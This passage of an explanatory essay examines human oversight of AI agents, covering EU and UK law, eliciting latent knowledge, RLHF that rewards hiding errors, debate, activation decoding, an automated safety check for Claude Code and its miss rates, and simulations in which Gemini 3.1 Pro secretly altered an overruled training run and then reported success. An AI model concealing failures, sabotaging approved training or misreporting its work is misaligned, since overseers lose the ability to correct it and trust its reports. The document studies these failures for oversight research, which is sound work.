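- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and none requires an overseer to have all the information the system used in a particular case. Someone who reviews credit scores has to understand what the system does badly and how to read a score, but doesn't need to be able to calculate one. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive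 this for policing and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that tidies supplier records probably isn't high-risk.

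Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, interprets "solely" as "without meaningful human intervention". On that reading, whether the right applies depends on what the person in the process contributes, and a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having somebody click a button.

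The UK has since put a similar test into its own version of the GDPR. On 5 February 2026, new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22, turning a general ban with exceptions into permission with safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The safeguards apply when a significant decision involves "no meaningful human involvement". That phrase needed explaining, since even the older academic term "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*).

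The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, offered an explanation in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person should review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome, and should have the ability to influence it and the authority to change it. She should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and she should take into account the relevant data behind the decision. She has to do this for every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. If an organisation does leave a significant decision entirely to a machine, the person affected can ask for a human review afterwards, which the ICO calls "human intervention" in *What are the ADM safeguards?*

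This is more demanding than Article 14 because it concerns what the reviewer does in each case as well as what the system enables her to do. It can still be fairly easy to satisfy. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. But if the clock is wrong, the manager won't discover that by reviewing its data.

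Many employers fall short of even this standard. The ICO reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it dealt with believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The ratings draw his attention away from the tool's worst mistakes, which are good candidates wrongly rated red. The ICO accepts a contrasting example in which the recruiter goes through every candidate's answers and can also consult material such as CVs.

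### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions that lawmakers and companies make about human oversight. Two are about technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person.

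Seven more assumptions concern how people and machines interact. People wrongly assume that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, and that overseers have the authority to decide. They also assume that people and machines work better together, that overseers have suitable means of overriding the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The remaining three assumptions are that overseers know what to do, can do it, and have the right intentions.

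Some of these points weaken the case for a less-informed approver. An approver who relies on disclosure needs the system to flag its difficult cases, but the EDPS notes that a system can detect high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has given it a way to hand over to a person. The EDPS also warns that a simple explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. It argues that overseers' awareness of a system's limitations isn't enough without safeguards in the system itself, but Article 14 requires only awareness for automation bias.

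Several of the EDPS's cases, though, are mainly about overseers who lacked time or power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, the staff responsible for reviewing the notices had targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

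More information would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides. These cases partly support the view, since they suggest that having less information than the system is often not the main obstacle. But the EDPS chose them to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often oversight fails.

Its figure for VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, is also hard to interpret. An outside audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges this may reflect trust in the tool, but doubts the officers were exercising independent judgment. Perfect reviewers of a system that was right 95% of the time would produce the same figure, so an agreement rate means little without the system's error rate.

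The EDPS still supports human oversight, but under better conditions. It recommends giving overseers enough time, training them on real examples of failure, and having outside auditors examine the people as well as the system. Where speed isn't essential, overseers can record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Two people can also judge an important case independently. If each catches half of all errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch three quarters. The gain is much smaller if both rely on the same summary from an agent, because neither person sees what the summary omits.

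The EDPS points to a method from airport security for keeping overseers alert. Software inserts images of fictional weapons or bombs into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out immediately whether they caught or missed one. Yin and colleagues' planted errors work much the same way. The EDPS also describes the researcher Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Laux's measures include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, publishing tests of how well the oversight works, and letting affected people go to court.

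In May 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload per shift, periodic tests of how well overseers decide without the system, and the authority to halt the whole system without reprisal. The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't be in use. That is sensible, but it leaves overseers watching systems that rarely fail, and the EDPS notes in its analysis that overseers become less vigilant when failures are rare. The planted anomalies listed near the end of the checklist are therefore more important to the EDPS's approach than their position suggests.

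### What the approver needs

Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS adopts: the overseer must have a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the system and suitable intentions. If the approver knows less than the AI, she needs at least one source of information that it doesn't control, because otherwise everything she receives may come from the AI. For the finance manager, a public register of companies might be enough. A clerk or a simple program could look up the 280 accounts and list every pair whose registration numbers differ. She could then refuse to merge the two companies in the same building without knowing about the email.

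She also needs time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can complete 48 in an eight-hour day with no breaks, but the loan reviewer described earlier received 300. His company would have to hire six more reviewers, send fewer proposals for approval, or accept that most get no real review. Under the ICO's draft guidance, any significant decision without a real review would count as solely automated.

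An approver needs a narrower competence than the AI's. Tong's chief executive doesn't have to read code, but she has to know that an independent test is possible and notice when an answer doesn't address her question. She also needs a rough idea of how often such proposals are faulty, because an alarm that should stop a rewrite if 30% of them are faulty should not stop it if only 1% are.

Finally, she must be able to refuse without losing too much by it. A refusal delays the project, colleagues may complain, and she may look foolish if the proposal was sound. Suppose a bad proposal costs her $5,000 and the company $100,000, as before, and a refusal costs each of them $1,000. She will refuse only when she thinks the chance of a bad proposal is above 20%, while the company would want her to refuse above 1%. Better information won't close that gap. The company has to reduce what she loses by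 refusing, for instance by protecting her from reprisals, as the EDPS recommends for people who halt a system.

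## The case for making the AI disclose what it knows

An approver with no independent source of information can judge a proposal only by what the AI shows her. Some researchers therefore want developers to build AI systems that disclose everything relevant to a decision, including facts that count against their own proposals. Such an AI would tell the finance manager about the 2023 email even if she never asked. The economists' argument for disclosure relied on proof the agent couldn't fake, but these researchers want to make the AI's own statements trustworthy. That is hard because developers shape an AI's behaviour largely through rewards, and people can't reliably reward true disclosures unless they can tell which disclosures are true.

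### Informed oversight

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of giving an overseer enough of an AI's knowledge to judge its actions correctly. The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An AI produces an output y and gets a reward B(y) from an overseer who actually wants to maximise U(y). If the AI can't predict the errors in her scores, maximising B(y) is the same from its point of view as maximising U(y), but if it can predict them, it may get a higher reward by exploiting them.

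An overseer can lack information that the AI has, even if she is cleverer than the AI. In one of Christiano's examples, she wants original art but can't distinguish it from plagiarism. She may be a far better judge of pictures, but only the AI knows which picture it copied. In another example, an agent defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer could watch all the network traffic and still miss an attack because she can't interpret what she sees.

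The overseer could refuse any proposal she doesn't understand, but Christiano argues that she would lose too much. Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator based on physics that nobody can follow. If she always refuses such designs, she will never benefit from the ones that are good for reasons she can't understand, while less careful competitors might. She could also ask for an explanation, but an AI that optimizes for approval will explain why its proposal is good, and she may need to hear why it is bad. Christiano's argument against refusal is convincing for research at the limits of human knowledge but weaker for supplier records, where a company loses little by rejecting a merge that nobody can explain.

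*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* borrows a remedy from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that punishments should be larger when detection is less certain. If a forbidden action gains the AI 10 points and the overseer catches it 1% of the time, a penalty above 1,000 points makes the AI lose points on average by taking it. The overseer doesn't have to understand most of what the AI does, but she must have some chance of catching every kind of forbidden action and must rarely penalise honest actions by mistake. With a 1,000-point penalty, mistakenly penalising 0.1% of honest actions loses the AI an average of one point per honest action.

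### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, poses the problem more precisely. In its example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions that lead to videos they would like.

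Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or alter the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one has gone. The predicted video looks fine in both cases, but the predictor couldn't have got it right without somehow taking the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, because the AI uses it without reporting it. They want to train another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions about it, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

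People can be sure of the answers only in simple cases, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Developers could train the reporter on those cases and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled:

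| Camera shows | What has happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| An empty pedestal | A thief has taken it | No | No |
| A diamond | A thief has taken it and altered the camera | No | Yes |

Human mistakes in the training labels favor the wrong reporter. If people label 10,000 training cases and get 1% of them wrong, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator disagrees with the 100 incorrect ones.

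The finance manager could have the same problem without any tampering. Suppose she asks her agent whether any of the 140 pairs is doubtful. A direct translator would mention the email, but a human simulator would predict what she would conclude from the matching method and the three sample pairs, and tell her that none is doubtful.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which would make tampering harder. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently capable AI might fool every camera, and because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They want a training method that works even in the worst case. To look for one, a researcher proposes a method and another describes a possible AI on which it would fail.

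Many proposals failed this test. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which covers outside submissions, discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the grounds that a human simulator says "yes" whenever the video shows a diamond, while a direct translator sometimes says "no". But a reporter could vary its answers enough to earn the reward by picking at random among the situations a person would consider possible, without revealing whether the diamond is there.

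The worst-case standard may be too strict. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening, but they worry because nobody can show that it would. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano describes a later approach that doesn't require the reporter to describe what happened. Researchers would check whether the AI predicts a diamond on camera for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is in the vault. An unusual reason would be a warning even if nobody could identify it.

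### How approval can reward concealment

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, and the developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies RLHF under partial observability, when the people comparing outputs see only part of what the AI saw or did.

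Suppose an AI's task is to install a program, and it succeeds 60% of the time. The overseer sees only a log, where each failure leaves an error message unless the AI suppresses it. She gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and she counts every clean log as a success. The AI then scores 0.6 on average if it leaves the error messages in the log, and 1.0 if it always suppresses them. Training will therefore teach the AI to hide errors, although hiding them doesn't make the installation more likely to succeed.

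An overseer can remove this advantage if she knows exactly which AI conceals. She then scores a clean log from the concealing AI at 0.6, its true chance of success, and her scores for the honest AI still average 0.6. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the overseer reasons perfectly and knows precisely how the AI behaves, the scores used in training are correct. They call this case unrealistic.

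If she is suspicious but can't tell the two AIs apart, concealment still pays. Suppose she values every clean log at 0.6. Concealed work earns 0.6 every time, while honest work earns it only when the installation succeeds, for an average of 0.36:

| What the overseer does | Average score for honest work | Average score for concealed work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every clean log | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Knows which AI conceals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
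| Distrusts every clean log equally | 0.36 | 0.6 |

If an error message scores 0 and a clean log scores any positive amount, the AI scores higher by hiding a failure than by reporting it. She could score an honest report of failure above a clean log, but then the AI would gain by failing. A better solution is to try the program herself now and then. If she tests the programs behind 10% of clean logs and trusts the rest, a hidden failure scores 1 point nine times out of ten. A penalty of more than 9 points when she catches one makes hiding a failure worse, on average, than admitting it.

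Lang and colleagues define two ways in which an AI can go wrong when an overseer sees only part of what happens. In "deceptive inflation", the AI gets a better score by making the overseer overestimate its work even more. In "overjustification", it does worse work in order to stop her underestimating it, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that he worked hard and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the overseer, an AI trained on partial observations that scores best without actually being the best must do at least one of these things.

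Pressing an AI to disclose more can lead to overjustification, where it gives the overseer more evidence than she wants. In one simulation, the AI can install a software package quietly or with a long log that the overseer would rather not read. If she is too suspicious of silence, the AI learns to produce the log. The finance manager's agent could likewise respond to her distrust by sending thousands of pages of evidence that she has no time to read.

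Developers might instead correct for what the overseer can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, giving the training process an exact model of the overseer's beliefs. The AI learned the best behaviour in three of them, whereas ordinary training had failed in all four. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors. When two outcomes produce identical logs, the overseer's feedback reveals only their average value to her, so the AI can't learn that she dislikes one of them. Lang and colleagues also attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was ambiguous too.

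### When an AI with the same goals doesn't ask

Tong's coding agent shared the chief executive's goals but didn't ask for review, because asking had a downside. Even when asking has no downside, an AI that knows things the approver doesn't may skip it while wanting exactly what the approver wants. The original argument for expecting an AI with shared goals to ask is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the game, an AI can act, shut itself down, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the AI off. If the person knows what she wants and the AI is unsure, the AI does best to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops one assumption, that the person knows everything the AI knows.

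In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one of them, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both, while not running it earns 0:

| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
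| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she should refuse if she has version 1.0, because running the code would earn −1 on average. She should approve if she has version 2.0, for an average of 2. Their overall average is then 1. They do best if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has code for version 2.0. They then earn 3, −1, 0 and 5 in the four equally likely cases, an average of 1.75.

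The AI skips asking for her approval in half of all cases, though it has no aims of its own. She knows that it asks only about code for version 2.0, so when it asks, she can infer the version, which is what she needs to know to make a good decision. If it asked every time, she would learn nothing from its requests.

If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would decide correctly in every case, and they would earn 3, 0, 0 and 5, an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the human without loss. This result is one of the best theoretical arguments for disclosure, because disclosure makes human approval compatible with good results.

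However, partial improvements in information can make the AI wait less often, even though they never lower the payoff when both sides play optimally. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits if the user knows only the first digit of her version number, and the two earn 1 on average. If she learns the full number, they can earn up to 4/3, but only if the AI runs one kind of code without waiting. If it always waited, they would earn only 7/6. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the AI send one more kind of message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

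The user gets a higher payoff when the AI doesn't ask, but she may still have grounds for complaint. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in a model may omit some of what she cares about, possibly including having the final say. Their examples also assume that asking doesn't itself lower the payoffs, that she is perfectly rational, and that both sides know each other's strategy. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice. Still, the result means that an approver can't infer bad intentions from an AI's failure to ask, or good intentions from its requests.

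Other work suggests that an AI can learn to ask a less capable person for help. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent crosses a small simulated world containing lava, with a simulated human who doesn't know where it is going. When the human intervenes, she picks at random among moves that avoid immediate danger. The agent still learned to ask for help near the lava, and the human learned to intervene there. However, she could tell which moves were safe, information that an approver often lacks.

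### Do models learn to mislead their evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches models to fool people. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

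The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from models before and after training, without knowing which was which. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two different automatic scorers that imitated human judgments. For programming, the model got a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests. Training made the models barely more correct, but people approved their work more often and accepted many more wrong outputs:

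| Task | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scorer built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, scorer based on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. But the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test an evaluator wrote.

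Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the experiment. The automatic scorers for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. During training, the model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the programming task, the training set-up cut off around a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code.

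Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general scorer and a newer model, and gave both the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the test with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the design deliberately limited information because human evaluators often have too little. That is a fair defence of limiting what the scorer sees, but it doesn't explain why the model should also be unable to see the answer.

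The original reading results are weak evidence about AI systems that withhold information they have, since the model mostly lacked the answer and learned to give persuasive guesses. The corrected version supports the case for disclosure because, when the scorer had the source text, training rewarded correct answers instead of persuasive ones. The programming result remains more troubling, because the students could run the code and still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs.

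### Debate before a judge who knows less

Another way to get information out of an AI is to set a second one against it. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to reveal whatever hurts the other's case. If one agent argued for merging the two suppliers in the same building and another argued for keeping them separate, the second would have a strong reason to find the email.

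Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same kind of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. The judges couldn't read the passage. Human judges got 88% of the answers right after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. AI judges got 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the passage, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence that no debater could fake.

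Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for a randomly chosen answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters and judges had the same information. Debate therefore seems to help more when judges lack information than when they have it but struggle to understand it.

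These experiments used models that are well out of date, and the advantage may not last as debaters improve. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had AI models of different strengths play four games that represent oversight. They estimated that an overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate against a system 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. In the other three games, which included finding hidden faults in code, the estimate was below 14%.

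A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that finding the flaw takes far more work than making the argument. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 to prevent this. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if small errors in estimating the parts of an argument don't change the conclusion much. It is unclear how many business or scientific questions satisfy that condition. For a judge who can't read the source, checking quotations is probably the more useful part of the method for now.

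### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also try to examine the AI's internal activity instead of relying on its statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. If those numbers contain the fact that the camera is faulty, an overseer might learn it without trusting the model's answer.

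Early results showed that such methods can easily fail on new cases. Researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's activations) scored 99.3% at detecting them, where guessing would score 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the programs from their own experiment, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on a model trained to deceive may therefore miss deception that arises by accident.

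*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns an activation into a readable description and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two models are trained together, and a description is judged by how well it allows the activation to be rebuilt, so nobody has to decide whether it sounds right. This matters for the vault problem because training on human judgments made the human simulator so hard to rule out. But a description can allow accurate reconstruction and still contain false statements.

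The method has already revealed things that models didn't mention. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that it was useful in the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, where it detected the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary, the decoded text indicated that a model thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

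*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also cautions that the text depends on which layer of the model researchers read, and that they should confirm a repeated theme independently before treating it as a finding. It warns that if developers rewarded models for harmless-looking descriptions, the models might learn to produce activations that satisfy the reader, just as the installing agent learned to produce clean logs. Developers can reduce this risk by using the method only for audits and not in training, though they may be tempted to retrain a model until the audit finds nothing.

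Audits work better with more access to the model. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model so that others could test their methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). The finance manager's company would usually be in the fourth team's position, since most businesses use AI models whose developers don't share their internals.

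Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, write of large language models on their research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For now, decoded text is most useful to an approver as a reason to ask further questions.

### Checking what an AI discloses

Overseers can sometimes get an AI to disclose what it knows just by asking better questions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI company where an agent objected to a planned training run and the project lead overruled it. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed a file so that the run left out the step it disliked, then reported that the run had completed successfully. When the lead asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary omitted any changes,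 the agent admitted what it had done.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 such simulations. One other model did so once in 20, and the remaining ten never did in a combined 200. Across all twelve models, agents interfered openly, telling the team, in 88 of 240 simulations. These figures don't measure how often agents mislead people in real work, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario to produce them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 simulations that it might be in a test. Still, most agents that went against instructions disclosed it without prompting, which somewhat supports the view that developers can train AI to be open.

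The lead's questions were specific and would have been reasonable before any release. The finance manager could ask whether the agent compared every pair against tax numbers and which files it failed to open. A false answer to a specific question is easier to expose than a vague assurance. But an agent that has hidden something may lie when asked, and one that never noticed the email can't disclose it.

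Somebody therefore has to compare the answers with something the agent doesn't control. For claims about what the agent did, this could be a record that other software keeps automatically. A record of which file the training run loaded would have exposed Gemini's change without Gemini having to disclose it. For claims about documents, the approver can check quotations against the originals. Claims about results need an independent test, such as running the installed program.

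Omissions are harder to check, because the approver doesn't know what to look for. The company could test for them by planting facts that the agent ought to disclose, such as emails showing that certain test suppliers are separate. If the company planted 60 facts and the agent reported them all, the company could be 95% confident that the agent discloses more than about 95% of facts of that kind. The approver shouldn't be able to guess the planted facts from what the agent showed her, because then an agent that only reports what she would believe anyway could pass.

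The agent must also be unable to recognise the test. The decoded activations suggest that models notice some tests without mentioning it, and an agent could be more candid in tests than in ordinary work. Companies can make tests harder to recognise by mixing planted facts into real tasks. Even then, they can test only for facts that some person already knows, so a perfect result is weaker evidence about flaws that only the AI has discovered than about supplier emails.

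## The case for setting limits instead of approving each action

The finance manager would need nearly five hours to check 140 pairs of suppliers, and her agent may send another list next month. Supporters of the fourth view think she should spend that time setting limits and checking results instead. Before the agent starts, she could have the software block any merge of accounts with different tax numbers and keep the old records so that she can undo any other merge. The agent would then work without asking her, and she could examine some of the merges afterwards. Supporters think people judge rules and finished work better than a long series of single steps, where vigilance takes effort and soon fades.

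### Before, during and after

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, divides the oversight of agents into steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Steering happens before the agent starts. The user can restrict which folders and outside services it may use, cap its computing time and require approval for certain actions. The user can also explain the task, revise the agent's plan or solve part of the problem for it. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work, approving intermediate results and stopping it if necessary. Post-hoc auditing means reviewing the output and records after the agent finishes.

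Permission prompts are a form of real-time monitoring, which Passi and Singh consider exceptionally difficult. The user has to interpret dense technical information while the agent keeps acting and changing its plan. Passi and Singh would keep approvals, but put deliberate stopping points where a person can still change the outcome.

They also set out four conditions for effective oversight. The user needs to know what the agent does well and badly, see its intermediate steps as well as its output, control its tools and permissions, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, yet builders of the agents Passi and Singh observed tended to emphasise it. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. The finance manager may well have a button that stops her agent, but she can't tell from her screen when to press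 it.

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents on set tasks and studies the outputs and records afterward instead of watching them live.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. But when the researchers reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With another fly, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

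A well-chosen check during the work can reveal some errors quickly. For a task about leg movements, the lead researcher looked at a plot of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when the fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier. He also described an error that the plot might not reveal. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

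Steering the agent was also difficult, and the researchers debated how much of the method to put in their instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent filled in the method with its own assumptions, but writing very detailed ones meant doing much of the scientific work for it. In one small experiment, the agent performed slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. A manager who tries to write rules against every possible mistake may similarly end up doing most of the job herself.

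Auditing can also take longer than the task. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two cities where US presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. The biologists found the fly error partly because finding agents' errors is their job, and an ordinary user would probably have accepted the figures.

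### An automated check in place of permission prompts

The largest test of this view so far began on August 14, 2026, when Anthropic started making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users previously had to approve many of the agent's commands. Now an AI classifier examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

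The user still has several decisions to make. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method, but it may ask her for permission instead. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself. She can add her own rules or choose a different default. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on.

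On October 22 the company announced that the same default would extend to most of its Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on individual and team plans. The change affects many people who don't write software and may find it harder to judge what the check allows.

Anthropic's case rests partly on a study of 1,053 paid testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands. Among real users, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and for those users an automated check adds protection without taking away any human judgment. In an earlier account of the system, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that moving to automated checks is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

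*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three of Anthropic's business customers who still personally approve actions that affect other people or are hard to undo. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses the automatic mode for all his coding and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when it had three proposed changes ready for him. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health configured the check not to approve emails or Slack messages. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto verifies each step by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they don't show how most users behave.

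The check is itself an AI system, so somebody has to assess it. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed the system since. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of that change.

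The check is a less-informed approver too, because it can read the command but has to infer what the user wanted. Its advantage over a person is that it doesn't get tired, but its mistakes may be more uniform. If one hurried employee misreads an instruction, a colleague may read it correctly, but a company that uses the same check everywhere may repeat its mistakes everywhere.

### Staged approval in Utah

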